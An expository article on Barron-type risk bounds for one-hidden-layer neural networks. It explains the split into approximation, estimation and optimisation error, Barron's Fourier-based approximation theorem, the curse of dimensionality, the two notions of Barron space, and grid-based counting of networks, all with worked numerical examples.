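# Barron-type risk bounds for neural networks: how network size and sample size trade off

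## What does a risk bound for a neural network say?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights to fit a set of examples. A risk bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the trained network's average error on new data. Barron-type bounds express that limit in terms of the size of the network and the number of training examples. They are named after the statistician Andrew Barron, who wrote the original for a 1991 workshop. The journal version, *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (Barron, 1994), shows that the limit is the sum of an approximation term, which shrinks as the network grows, and an estimation term, which increases with the size of the network but shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

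### The prediction problem

Suppose someone wants to predict a number Y from d other numbers, collected in a list X. Y might be the sale price of a house and X twenty measurements of the house, so that d = 20. The standard model, which Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use as a running example in their survey, is

Y = f₀(X) + noise.

Here f₀ is the target function, the average price of houses with measurements X. The noise is the part of the price that the measurements do not determine, and it averages zero and does not depend on X. The developer has n examples, independent draws of (X, Y) from the same distribution, and never observes f₀.

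The risk of a predictor f is its expected squared error on a fresh example:

R(f) = E[(Y − f(X))²],

where E stands for the average over the distribution of (X, Y). The word has nothing to do with danger. Even f₀ has some risk, because nobody can predict the noise. That unavoidable amount is the Bayes risk, the lowest risk any predictor could reach, and in this model it equals the variance of the noise. Excess risk is whatever a predictor has on top of it.

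For squared error, excess risk has a simple form. Write the error Y − f(X) as the noise plus the gap f₀(X) − f(X), and square it. The cross term averages to zero because the noise does, and what remains is

R(f) − R(f₀) = E[(f(X) − f₀(X))²].

If the noise has variance 4 and a predictor is 3 too high everywhere, its risk is 13, the Bayes risk is 4 and the excess risk is 9. Risk weights each input by how often it occurs. A predictor can therefore have a tiny excess risk and still perform badly on rare inputs, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

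### The network

Barron's theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, which computes

f(x) = c₀ + c₁φ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + c_mφ(a_m·x + b_m).

Each of the m hidden units takes a weighted sum of the d inputs, adds an offset, and applies a fixed function φ, the activation. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs plus a constant. The activation has to be nonlinear, since otherwise the network is just a linear function of x plus a constant, however many units it has. Each unit has d + 2 parameters, so the network has m(d + 2) + 1 in total, including the constant. A network with 100 units and 20 inputs has 2,201 parameters.

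Barron used sigmoid units, whose activation is bounded and levels off at both ends. One example is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1. Most recent theory uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(t, 0), which is zero when t is negative and equals t when t is positive.

Width is the number of units in the widest hidden layer, so a one-hidden-layer network has width m. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one hidden layer into the next. Depth, L, is the number of layers. Jiao and colleagues include the output layer in this count, while Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, count only hidden layers.

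Nobody can compute the risk, because it depends on an unknown distribution, but a developer can compute the empirical risk, which is the average squared error on the n training examples. The empirical risk minimiser is the network in the chosen class with the smallest empirical risk. A different sample of n houses would give a different minimiser, so theorems usually bound the minimiser's excess risk either on average over samples or with high probability.

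### Three sources of error

Fix the class of networks with m units and call three of its members f_m, f̂ and f̃. The network f_m has the lowest risk in the class, f̂ is the empirical risk minimiser, and f̃ is the network that the training algorithm actually delivers. The excess risk of f̃ then splits exactly, because the intermediate risks cancel:

R(f̃) − R(f₀) = [R(f_m) − R(f₀)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_m)] + [R(f̃) − R(f̂)].

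The bracketed terms are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. The approximation error is the gap that remains with m units even if f₀ is known exactly. The estimation error, which many recent papers call statistical error, comes from choosing the weights from a finite sample. The optimisation error comes from training that stops short of the best fit.

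Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, the founders of statistical learning theory, introduced the split into approximation and estimation in the 1970s, according to Brown and Ali's *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (2024). In 2007, Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* added the optimisation error, because computing time is often the limit when there is a lot of data, and exact minimisation wastes it. A larger class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, which more examples lower. Looser optimisation saves time but raises the optimisation error, though on some samples a network that hasn't been fully optimised can have lower risk than f̂, which makes the third bracket negative. Jiao and colleagues avoid this by measuring optimisation error on the training sample, where f̂ is the best by definition.

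Most Barron-type theorems assume that training finds f̂, so the optimisation error is zero. For squared error, two terms are then enough. Write ‖g − h‖ for the root-mean-square gap between two functions, averaged over X, so that the excess risk of f̂ is ‖f̂ − f₀‖². The triangle inequality gives

‖f̂ − f₀‖ ≤ ‖f_m − f₀‖ + ‖f̂ − f_m‖.

For any two numbers, (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², because the difference between the two sides is (a − b)². Squaring the triangle inequality therefore gives

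‖f̂ − f₀‖² ≤ 2‖f_m − f₀‖² + 2‖f̂ − f_m‖².

Ma and Yang start their analysis from an inequality of this form, and Barron uses the triangle inequality for the same purpose. The resulting bound is only slightly loose. With gaps of 0.3 and 0.4, the excess risk is at most 0.49 and the inequality gives 0.50. The estimation term now has a slightly different meaning, because it is the squared gap between two networks. Two networks can be far from each other even when they are equally far from f₀, and the exact split would count no estimation error in that case.

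### How this differs from bias and variance

The trade-off between approximation error and estimation error is similar to the trade-off between bias and variance in statistics textbooks, but it is not the same, though many papers treat it as such. Bias is the squared gap between f₀ and the average of the predictors that training would produce over all possible samples of size n. Variance is the scatter of those predictors around their average. Brown and Ali proved that the bias equals the approximation error plus part of the expected estimation error, and that the variance equals the optimisation error plus the rest of the estimation error.

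Their simplest example uses stumps, functions with a single step. One stump jumps from 6.1 to 9 at x = 1.6, and another jumps from 7 to 9.8 at x = 2.1. Their average is 8 between the two jumps, so it has three levels and is not a stump. It can fit the data better than any stump. The estimation part of the bias is then negative, so the bias understates how limited the class is. In an experiment with decision trees, Brown and Ali found that the bias fell to zero beyond depth 6 while the approximation error stayed positive.

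This can also happen with neural networks, since the average of two networks with m units may need 2m units. In ordinary linear least squares, however, the fits average to the best linear predictor, so the two splits give the same numbers.

### Barron's 1994 result

By 1990 theorists knew that one-hidden-layer networks could approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region if they had enough units. Halbert White had also shown that the risk of a trained network converges to the lowest possible value as the network and the sample grow together. Neither result gave a rate, so a developer could not use them to work out how many units a given accuracy required.

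Barron obtained a rate by restricting the target functions. The Fourier transform writes a function as a sum of waves, each with a frequency ω and a magnitude. The Barron constant C_f multiplies each wave's magnitude by its frequency and adds up the results:

C_f = ∫ |ω| |F(ω)| dω,

where F is the Fourier transform of the target and |ω| is the sum of the absolute values of the frequency's d coordinates. The wave cos(3x₁) has C_f = 3, and the faster wave cos(30x₁) has C_f = 30. A function with a large constant has a lot of fast variation.

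For targets with a finite C_f, the theorem in the notation above is

average excess risk ≤ A · C_f²/m + B · (m d/n) · log n,

where A and B are constants and the logarithm is natural. The approximation term C_f²/m halves when the number of units doubles. It also depends on the square of C_f, so moving from cos(3x₁) to cos(30x₁) takes a hundred times as many units for the same guarantee. The estimation term is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, times a logarithm, and it doubles when the number of units doubles. Many later bounds have the same shape. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) gives the classical pattern for P parameters as an approximation error of order P^(−τ), for some positive τ, balanced against an estimation error of order P/n.

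The theorem assumes that each input coordinate lies between −1 and 1, that the responses lie in a known interval, and that the developer clips the network's outputs to that interval. The weights must be bounded and come from a fine grid, and the network must have the lowest squared training error of all the networks with such weights. The developer must also know an upper bound on C_f in advance, though Barron proved a risk bound of the same form without this requirement by adding a complexity penalty to the training error.

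### What the unspecified constants leave open

Barron's constants A and B may depend on the choice of sigmoid and the range of the responses, but they do not depend on the target, the network size, the dimension or the sample size. He notes that explicit versions are possible but messy, and works one out for a ramp-shaped sigmoid.

Even with A and B unspecified, the bound can be used for comparisons. If the number of units grows tenfold and the number of examples slightly more than a hundredfold, the bound falls at least tenfold whatever A and B are. But its absolute value depends on them. With C_f = 1, d = 20, m = 100 and a million examples, the approximation term is 0.01 and the estimation term about 0.028 if both constants equal 1. If both constants are 50, the bound is near 1.9, which may be larger than the risk of predicting the same price for every house.

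The bound is also uninformative when it exceeds the largest possible squared error, which is fixed because responses and clipped predictions lie in the same interval. Barron observes that the theorem is trivially true once m d exceeds n/log n. With a million examples and 20 inputs, this happens at about 3,600 units.

An upper bound limits the error for every target and input distribution that meets its conditions. A particular problem may be much easier than the worst of these, so a rising estimation term is not evidence that the actual error rises. Bottou and Bousquet remark that people commonly accept upper bounds as a realistic guide to actual convergence rates, and can fall back on saying that they are studying guaranteed rates. An upper bound is enough to support a claim about guaranteed rates, but a claim about actual rates also needs a matching lower bound, which is a proof that no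 method can do better over the same class of targets.

### The curse of dimensionality

Before Barron, the usual assumption about f₀ was smoothness: the target has s derivatives of bounded size. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the best possible rate under that assumption. In terms of excess risk, it is

n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

This is a minimax rate, the fastest rate at which any method's worst-case error over the class can fall as the sample grows.

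A simple estimator shows why the rate depends on the dimension d when s = 1. It divides the input cube into cells of side h and predicts, in each cell, the average response of the training examples in it. The target varies within a cell by an amount proportional to h, which contributes a squared error of order h². A cell holds about n·h^d examples, so noise contributes an error of order 1/(n·h^d). Setting the two equal gives h = n^(−1/(2+d)) and an excess risk of order n^(−2/(2+d)). The estimator needs examples in nearly all the cells, and cutting each of 20 inputs just in half already makes 2^20 cells, more than a million.

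With s = 1 and d = 20 the exponent is 2/22, or 1/11. Halving the excess risk then takes 2^11 = 2,048 times as much data.

| Inputs, d | Exponent for s = 1 | Data multiplier to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2/7 | 11 |
| 20 | 1/11 | 2,048 |
| 100 | 1/51 | about 2 × 10^15 |

This exponential growth of the required sample size with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality. Smoother targets need fewer samples, but to keep the same exponent, the number of bounded derivatives must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, an exponent of 1/2 requires ten bounded derivatives.

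If the developer chooses the network size to suit the sample, Barron's risk bound is of order C_f·((d/n) log n)^(1/2). The exponent is 1/2 for every d, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data, plus a little more because of the logarithm, whether there are 5 inputs or 100. Barron called this surprising.

Barron's theorem does not contradict Stone's, because the two concern different sets of functions. Jiao and colleagues stress that for general smooth functions nobody can remove the dimension from the rate without further structure, and a finite C_f is one such structure. How restrictive this condition is depends on the target. Barron warns that C_f can itself grow exponentially with d, as it does for many products of one-variable functions. The total Fourier magnitudes of the factors multiply, so twenty factors with a magnitude of 2 each give 2^20. For other targets C_f is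 much smaller. The bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2), with |x| the ordinary length of x, has a C_f of about 0.8d, which is 16 for twenty inputs.

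## How fast does the approximation error fall as the network grows?

The approximation term in Barron's risk bound, C_f²/m, comes from an earlier theorem that involves no data or training. In *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Barron (1993) proved that the squared error between a known target f and the best network with m hidden units falls at least as fast as 1/m, whatever the number of inputs.

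### The theorem

Suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius r around the origin. The Barron constant C_f is the same integral as before, except that |ω| is now the ordinary length of the frequency vector instead of the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, which suits the cube in the 1994 paper. Each measure of ω suits its region because it determines the largest value ω·x can reach there, which is how far the wave's phase can move.

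If C_f is finite, then for every m and every distribution of X on the ball there is a network f_m with m sigmoid units such that

E[(f(X) − f_m(X))²] ≤ (2rC_f)²/m.

The bound holds for any sigmoid, including a step from 0 to 1. In a note added in proof, Barron removed the factor 2, which improves the bound to (rC_f)²/m. With r = 1 and C_f = 3, a network with 900 units can achieve a squared error of at most 0.01.

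The distribution of X is arbitrary, so it can put equal weight on each of n training inputs. Some network with m units therefore comes equally close to f on those inputs.

### Why m random units are enough

The proof writes f as an average of single units and then draws m of them at random. It has four steps.

First, the Fourier formula writes f(x) − f(0) as a sum of waves. A wave with frequency ω and phase θ contributes cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ, multiplied by its magnitude |F(ω)|. Write C for rC_f, and pick each frequency with probability r|ω||F(ω)|/C. These probabilities add up to 1 by the definition of C_f. To compensate for the unequal probabilities, rescale each wave to

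(C / r|ω|) · (cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ).

Then f(x) − f(0) is exactly the average of the rescaled waves. A cosine never has a slope steeper than 1, and |ω·x| is at most r|ω| on the ball, so every rescaled wave stays between −C and C.

Second, each wave is a limit of averages of steps. A wave varies only along the direction of ω, so it is a function of one number z between −1 and 1, with slope at most C. A staircase can follow such a function arbitrarily closely. The heights of its steps add up to at most C between z = 0 and z = 1, and at most C between −1 and 0, for a total of at most 2C. The staircase is therefore a weighted average of single steps of height 2C, some going up and some going down. Since f − f(0) is an average of waves, it is also a limit of averages of such steps.

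Third, a very steep sigmoid is almost a step function. For the logistic function, inner weights of order √m·log m are large enough to keep the 1/m rate. Barron needed to know how large the weights must be because the estimation half of the theory requires them to be bounded.

Finally, we draw m steps independently from the average and let the network be their mean. At any fixed input, one draw has mean f(x) − f(0) and variance at most (2C)², so the mean of m draws has variance at most (2C)²/m. The expected squared error, averaged over the inputs, is therefore also at most (2C)²/m, so at least one network must have an error that small. Letting the steps run from −C to C removes the factor 2 and changes only the constant c₀.

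The variance calculation does not depend on the number of inputs, just as an opinion poll's accuracy depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country. Barron credits the sampling argument to Maurey.

### Adding one unit at a time

The sampling argument proves that a good network exists, but drawing the units requires the Fourier transform of f. Jones found a more practical construction, which Barron refined. It adds units one at a time. At each stage it multiplies the current network by α, adds 1 − α times a new unit, and chooses α and the new unit to minimise the squared error. The earlier units keep their inner weights.

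Let e be the squared error before a stage and b the largest possible size of a unit. If the new unit came at random from the average in the sampling argument, the expected squared error would be at most α²e + (1 − α)²b². The best α makes this b²e/(b² + e), and some unit does at least as well as the random one. So the new error e′ satisfies

1/e′ ≥ 1/e + 1/b².

The reciprocal of the error grows by at least 1/b² with every unit, so after m units the error is at most b²/m. Each search can miss the minimum by an amount of order 1/m² without worsening the rate. Finding a single unit is still hard because its error surface can have many local minima, and Barron did not know whether any algorithm could do this in time polynomial in d.

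### Networks against fixed basis functions

Polynomials, splines and Fourier series also approximate a function by a weighted sum of simpler ones. The difference is that the simpler functions are the same for every target, and only their weights change. Barron proved that this is costly. Take inputs spread uniformly over the unit cube, and choose any m basis functions in advance. Then some target with C_f ≤ C has a squared error of at least

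(C²/(46,000·d²)) · m^(−2/d),

even with the best weights. To halve this lower bound, m must grow by a factor of 2^(d/2), which is 1,024 for 20 inputs. To halve the upper bound for networks, m only has to double.

The proof uses the 2m lowest-frequency cosine waves that fit the cube, which are all uncorrelated. Weighted sums of m fixed functions form a space of at most m dimensions, which can reproduce on average at most half of the squared size of 2m uncorrelated waves. For at least one wave, the squared error is therefore at least half of the wave's squared size. In d dimensions, the frequencies of these 2m waves are at most of order d·m^(1/d). A wave of that frequency can have a height of order C/(d·m^(1/d)) without its Barron constant exceeding C, and squaring the height gives the bound.

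Networks with adjustable inner weights do not form a space of this kind, since the sum of two networks with m units may need 2m units. Their units can also be chosen to suit the target. If f is a single wave, all m units can point in its direction, which makes the problem one-dimensional, and the squared error falls like 1/m². A fixed basis has to cover every direction in advance. The lower bound also applies to networks whose inner weights are fixed before training, even at random, because training then changes only the outer weights.

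With 20 inputs, the lower bound on the error for fixed functions rises above the upper bound for networks only at about 25 million units, because of the constants in the bounds. The theorem proves that networks eventually have a smaller error for the worst target in the class, but it doesn't prove a large advantage at ordinary sizes.

### How large is C_f?

For a single wave, all of the Fourier magnitude is at one frequency (and its mirror image), so C_f is the length of that frequency. The wave sin(3x₁ + 4x₂) has C_f = 5 on a ball. On a cube the constant is 3 + 4 = 7, because the corners stick out further. Adding a hundred inputs that the wave ignores changes neither number. Extra inputs also don't change the constant of a function g(a·x) that varies only along one direction a of length 1. On a ball, this constant equals that of the one-variable function g.

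The Gaussian bump exp(−|x|²/2) has the standard normal density as its Fourier transform, so its C_f is the average length of a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The average squared length is d, so C_f is at most √d, or about 4.5 for 20 inputs. (The figure of 0.8d for the same bump applies to the cube.) On the ball of radius 1, the bound for 20 inputs is then 20/m. But the bump only varies between 0.61 and 1 on that ball, so a constant can approximate it with a squared error below 0.04. The bound doesn't improve on that until the network has about 500 units.

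Barron gives an example with infinitely many inputs, in which x is a whole signal over a time interval. The target is a Gaussian-shaped function of the signal with C_f at most 1, and the bound on the unit ball is 4/m.

For products of one-variable functions, the dependence of the constant on d has an exact formula. If each of the d factors has a total Fourier magnitude a and a Barron constant c, the constant of the product on the cube is

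d · c · a^(d−1).

The Gaussian bump is such a product with a = 1, so its constant stays small. If a is 1.1, the last factor is about 6 for 20 inputs and about 12,500 for 100 inputs. Many radial functions, which depend only on the length of x, also have exponentially large constants, because the integral for C_f contains a factor |ω|^d in polar coordinates. For these, Barron suggests giving the network the squares of the inputs as additional inputs. A function of the sum of squares then depends on a single direction, and its constant no longer depends on d.

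A sufficiently smooth function has a finite C_f, but not necessarily a small one. For a function of d inputs, it is enough that the partial derivatives are continuous up to order d/2 + 2, rounded down, which is order 12 for 20 inputs. The resulting estimate of C_f is a sum over partial derivatives whose number grows exponentially with d.

A constant that grows only polynomially can also be too large to be useful. For a decision tree with T nodes that reads d yes-or-no inputs, the quantity corresponding to rC_f is at most πdT. With 100 nodes and 20 inputs, that is about 6,300, and the bound is about 39 million divided by m. The bound therefore falls below 1 only when m exceeds about 39 million, although there are only about a million possible inputs.

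A network can approximate a function well even when the constant is large, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error. Barron's example is the majority vote of d bits. A single step unit computes it exactly, although the sum of the Fourier magnitudes in its standard expansion on those bits grows faster than any polynomial in d.

### Two meanings of "Barron space"

The proof uses the Fourier transform only to show that f is an average of steps. The sampling argument works for any average of steps, even if its Fourier transform is not well behaved. This has led to two different classes of functions, both called Barron spaces.

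The spectral Barron class, which is defined without reference to a network, contains the functions for which the integral of (1 + |ω|)^s |F(ω)| is finite for a chosen power s. Barron's condition corresponds to s = 1.

A function's variation norm is the smallest number c such that weighted sums of units, with absolute outer weights adding up to at most c, come arbitrarily close to the function. For ReLU units, the inner weights must also have length 1, since otherwise larger inner weights would allow smaller outer weights. The variation space contains all functions with a finite variation norm, and it depends on the activation. E, Ma and Wu introduced the ReLU version under the name Barron space, and *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that Bach had described the same space as F₁. The sampling argument gives a squared error of order (variation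 norm)²/m for every function in the variation space.

Whether the variation space contains the spectral class for a given s depends on the unit. Barron's proof shows that the variation space of step units contains the spectral class with s = 1. For ReLU units, Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022) proved in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary* that s must be at least 2. Earlier work had shown that s = 2 suffices, as *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

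The reason can be seen by building a one-dimensional wave. With step units, the outer weights must supply the wave's changes in height, which are proportional to its frequency. ReLU units require them to supply its changes in slope, which are proportional to the frequency squared. For the k-th power of the ReLU, the requirement is s = k + 1, and *Embeddings between Barron spaces with higher order activation functions* (2023) proves inclusions of this kind.

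The reverse inclusions fail. A single step unit is in the variation space of steps but is discontinuous, whereas every function with a finite C_f is continuously differentiable. A single ReLU unit has a kink, which the spectral class with s = 2 does not allow. The ReLU variation space is also limited. It contains only Lipschitz functions (those with bounded slope), and according to *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions* (2020), the smoothness sufficient for membership increases with the dimension.

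ReLU networks can still approximate targets with a finite C_f. Berzal (2026) notes in *The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* that the difference max(t, 0) − max(t − 1, 0) of two ReLU units is a bounded ramp. This ramp is a sigmoid in Barron's sense, so 2m ReLU units achieve his rate. However, the ramps have to become steeper as m grows, which increases the outer weights of the normalised units. The distinction therefore matters most for norm-based bounds, whose estimation error depends on the size of the weights.

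Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, give one definition that covers both the variation space and the spectral class. They choose an activation and a penalty function φ that grows at least as fast as the activation. A unit with inner weights w and offset b has a penalty of φ(|w| + |b|) times the absolute value of its outer weight. The norm of a function is the smallest total penalty over all ways of writing it as a weighted sum (or integral) of units. The k-th power of the ReLU with φ(t) = 1 + t^k gives the variation space, and waves with φ(t) = (1 + t)^s give the spectral class for s ≥ 1. One space lies inside another if each unit of the first is a weighted sum of units of the second with a comparable penalty. Barron's method of writing waves as sums of steps is an example, and a Taylor expansion similarly writes waves in terms of powers of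 the ReLU.

The cost function φ also controls smoothness, and Lu and Zhang used it as a training penalty. They trained networks of 500 and 1,000 sine units on noisy values of a sum of ten Gaussian-shaped functions, each varying in one direction, and repeated this 20 times. With one input and 1,000 units, the average relative error of the fourth derivative was 546 without a penalty, 8.8 with a linear φ and 0.65 with a quartic one. The error of the function itself fell only slightly, from 0.021 to between 0.017 and 0.020. With five inputs, the penalties again stabilised the derivatives, but the function's error rose from 0.043 without a penalty to 0.081 with an exponential φ. Doubling the units from 500 to 1,000 did not halve the squared error, but noise and imperfect training also affect these runs, so they don't test the 1/m rate.

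### The sharp rate for one hidden layer

Independent draws are slightly wasteful, because two of them can land on nearly the same unit. Makovoz used this in the 1990s to improve on the 1/m rate for certain sigmoids, and others later did so for ReLU units. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths*, found the best exponent for every power k of the ReLU, where k = 0 means steps. For targets in the variation space of the unit, the squared error is of order

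m^(−1 − (2k+1)/d).

A normalised unit has d free parameters, d − 1 for its direction and one for its offset. The set of possible units can therefore be divided into about m cells, each of width about m^(−1/d). Within a cell, combinations of a few fixed units can approximate all the others, just as a polynomial through a few points approximates a smooth curve. Random sampling is needed only for the small remainder.

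The size of the remainder depends on how smoothly a unit's output changes with its parameters. Shifting a step function by δ changes its output by 1 on a strip of width δ, so the root-mean-square change is of order δ^(1/2). Each power of the ReLU adds one order of smoothness, so for the k-th power the remainder is of order m^(−(k+1/2)/d). Sampling multiplies this by m^(−1/2), and squaring the product gives the rate.

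| Inputs, d | Exponent for steps | Exponent for ReLU | Exponent for squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

Smoother units have smaller variation spaces, so the columns apply to different classes of target functions. The table is therefore not a reason to replace the ReLU with its square.

The matching lower bound covers networks whose outer weights stay bounded. Siegel and Xu proved it by finding many nearly uncorrelated functions in the variation space, as Barron did with cosine waves. They also proved that no other method can do better on these targets if it must be stable or its parameters must depend continuously on the target. For m fixed basis functions, the best possible squared error is of order m^(−(2k+1)/d), which is a factor of m worse than the network's. With ReLU units and 20 inputs,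 using ten times as many fixed functions reduces the squared error by a factor of 1.4, compared with 14 for ten times as many adjustable units.

The same techniques can be used to measure how much larger the variation space is than the spectral class. *Spectral Barron space for deep neural network approximation* (2023) quotes papers that claim the spectral class is considerably smaller. Siegel and Xu compared how accurately b bits can describe a function from each class, with s = k + 1 for the spectral class. The worst-case error is larger for the variation space by a factor of about b^(1/(2d)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million bits and 20 inputs, that factor is only 1.4, so by this measure the classes are close in high dimension, even though only the variation space contains functions with kinks. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) also restates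 the approximation theorem for powers of the ReLU in terms of bits.

The sharper exponent helps little in practice when the dimension is high. With 100 inputs and ReLU units, a thousandfold increase in the number of units reduces the error by only 1.23 times more than the 1/m rate would. Siegel and Xu also warn that the constants in their rates, which depend on d, may be quite large.

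## Why do more parameters need more data?

The 1993 approximation theorem guarantees that a good network with m units exists, but the developer still has to find it using n noisy examples. Each network's average error on the sample differs from its risk by chance, and among many networks, some will have a sample error far below their risk. Adding parameters gives the developer more networks to choose from, so the developer needs more examples to avoid choosing one that fits the sample well only by chance.

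The estimation term in Barron's 1994 bound, (md/n) log n, grows with the number of parameters, which is about md, and shrinks as the sample size n grows. His derivation replaces the networks with a finite list of K candidates. Choosing from the list adds about (log K)/n to the excess risk, and log K is about md times a logarithm.

### Choosing from a list

We rescale the responses to lie between 0 and 1 and clip every prediction to the same range. If the interval has length b instead, all the errors below are multiplied by b². We also assume for now that the target f₀ is one of the K candidates.

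For a candidate f, let D be its extra squared error on one example:

D = (Y − f(X))² − (Y − f₀(X))².

The mean of D over fresh examples is the excess risk r of f. The empirical risk minimiser fits the sample at least as well as f₀, so its average D on the sample is at most zero. A bad candidate can therefore be selected only if its sample average falls at least r below its true mean.

A crude bound on this probability uses only the fact that D lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how likely an average of bounded numbers is to fall far from its mean, gives a probability of at most exp(−nr²/2). With K candidates, the probability that some bad one wins is at most K times as large, which is small once r is well above √(2(log K)/n).

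The crude argument ignores the fact that D varies less for better candidates. Write g for f − f₀, so that D = g² − 2g·noise. The cross term in D² averages to zero because the noise does, so the mean of D² is

E[g⁴] + 4E[g²·noise²].

Since g lies between −1 and 1, g⁴ is at most g². The noise variance is at most 1/4, because Y lies in an interval of length 1. Each term is therefore at most E[g²] = r, so the variance of D is at most 2r.

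The average of D over n examples then has a standard deviation of at most √(2r/n). To fall r below its mean, the average must be at least √(rn/2) standard deviations low, which for a bell curve has a probability of at most exp(−rn/4). Multiplying this by K shows that bad candidates are unlikely to win once r is well above 4(log K)/n. *Complexity Regularization for Squared Error Loss* (Nowak, 2007) gives the rigorous version, which is also due to Barron and uses the Craig–Bernstein inequality instead of the bell curve.

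With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the crude threshold is 0.037 and the refined one is 0.0028. Both thresholds depend on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so going from 1,000 candidates to 1,000,000 doubles the refined threshold.

Clipping matters in the step from g⁴ to g². Suppose an unclipped network is exactly right except on one input in 10,000, where it is off by 100. Its excess risk is 1, but a sample of 10,000 examples contains no such input 37% of the time, and the network then shows no excess error on the sample. Barron notes that his earlier theorem also covers some unbounded responses, including those with normally distributed noise.

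The faster rate also depends on the loss. *Radial Basis Function Networks and Complexity Regularization in Function Learning* (Krzyżak and Linder, 1998) studies networks whose units respond to the distance between the input and a centre. Its estimation bound has the square root for general losses but not for squared error.

### When the target is not on the list

Suppose Y is 1 with probability 50.5% and 0 otherwise, and the list contains only two predictors, "always 0" and "always 1". The second has a risk 0.01 lower than the first. In a sample of 10,000, the share of ones has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the wrong predictor makes fewer errors in about one sample in six. Choosing the predictor with fewer errors therefore adds about 0.0016 to the risk on average, more than 20 times (log 2)/n.

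Lecué proved in *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification* that a method restricted to returning one of K classifiers cannot in general get closer to the best one than order √((log K)/n). For squared error and similar losses, a suitably weighted average of the classifiers can get within order (log K)/n of the best one.

Barron's theorem keeps the faster rate by comparing the chosen network's excess risk with a multiple of the best candidate's. In the example, the best candidate's excess risk is about 0.245, so even a multiple of 1.1 allows an extra 0.025, far more than 0.0016. For targets with a finite Barron constant, the multiple changes only the constant factor in the C_f²/m term.

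If no network can approach the target, however, the multiple applies to an error that never falls to zero. In *Penalized least squares, model selection, convex hull classes and neural nets*, Cheang and Barron (2001) therefore compared the chosen network with the best function in the convex class, which contains all weighted averages of units up to a given scale c. The multiple of 4 then applies only to the gap between networks with m units and that best function, and this gap is at most 4c²/m.

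### Putting the weights on a grid

The weights of a network can take infinitely many values, so K is infinite until someone rounds them. Barron limits the weights first. In each unit, the absolute values of the d input weights add up to at most τ, and the offset is also at most τ in size. The absolute values of the outer weights add up to at most C, which is also the assumed limit on C_f. He then rounds to a grid with a precision ε:

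| Parameter | Number of them | Grid spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | md | ε/d |
| Offsets | m | ε |
| Outer weights | m | Cε/m |
| Constant | 1 | Cε |

Lemma 1 shows that rounding barely changes the network's output. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, so rounding the input weights moves a unit's weighted sum by at most ε, and rounding the offset moves it by at most another ε. If the activation has height and slope at most v, with v at least 1, the unit's output moves by at most 2vε. The outer weights add up to at most C, so all the units together move the network's output by at most 2vCε. Rounding the outer weights adds at most vCε, and rounding the constant adds at most Cε. The total is at most

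4vCε

for every input at once. The activation must have a bounded slope for this to work.

Lemma 2 counts the grid points. The permitted input weights of one unit fill a region of volume (2τ)^d/d!, and a grid cell has volume (ε/d)^d. Dividing gives (2τ/ε)^d · d^d/d!, which is at most (2eτ/ε)^d, where e ≈ 2.718. So each weight contributes a factor of 2eτ/ε, and the finer spacing ε/d costs only the factor e. Allowing for cells that straddle the boundary, and treating the other parameters in the same way, gives

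log K ≤ P · log(2e(1 + τ)/ε), with P = m(d + 2) + 1.

The metric entropy of a class at accuracy δ is the logarithm of the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within δ of at least one of them. With δ = 4vCε, the two lemmas bound the metric entropy of the networks by P · log(8evC(1 + τ)/δ).

A network with 100 units and 20 inputs has P = 2,201 parameters. If v = C = 1, τ = 20 and ε = 0.01, every such network is within 0.04 of one on the grid, and log K is about 20,600. That is 13.5 bits per parameter, so a file of under 4 kilobytes can specify any network on the grid. Making the grid ten times finer raises log K by only a quarter, while doubling the number of units doubles it.

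### Is the count too generous?

Different weights can give the same function, so the grid counts some functions more than once. Multiplying the inner weights and offset of a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing its outer weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, and so does reordering the units. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) worked out how much these redundancies matter for networks with bounded weights in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. Accounting for rescaling removes one parameter per unit from the count, and accounting for reordering divides the number of functions by the number of possible orders.

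For the network with 100 units, this leaves 2,101 parameters instead of 2,201, and the reordering lowers log K by 364. Barron had noticed that fixing the total size of each sigmoid's input weights also leaves 2,101. Deng and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so the reduced exponent is correct for a fixed network. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) had already given lower bounds that scale like the usual grid counts. The proportionality between log K and the number of parameters therefore comes from the networks, not the grid.

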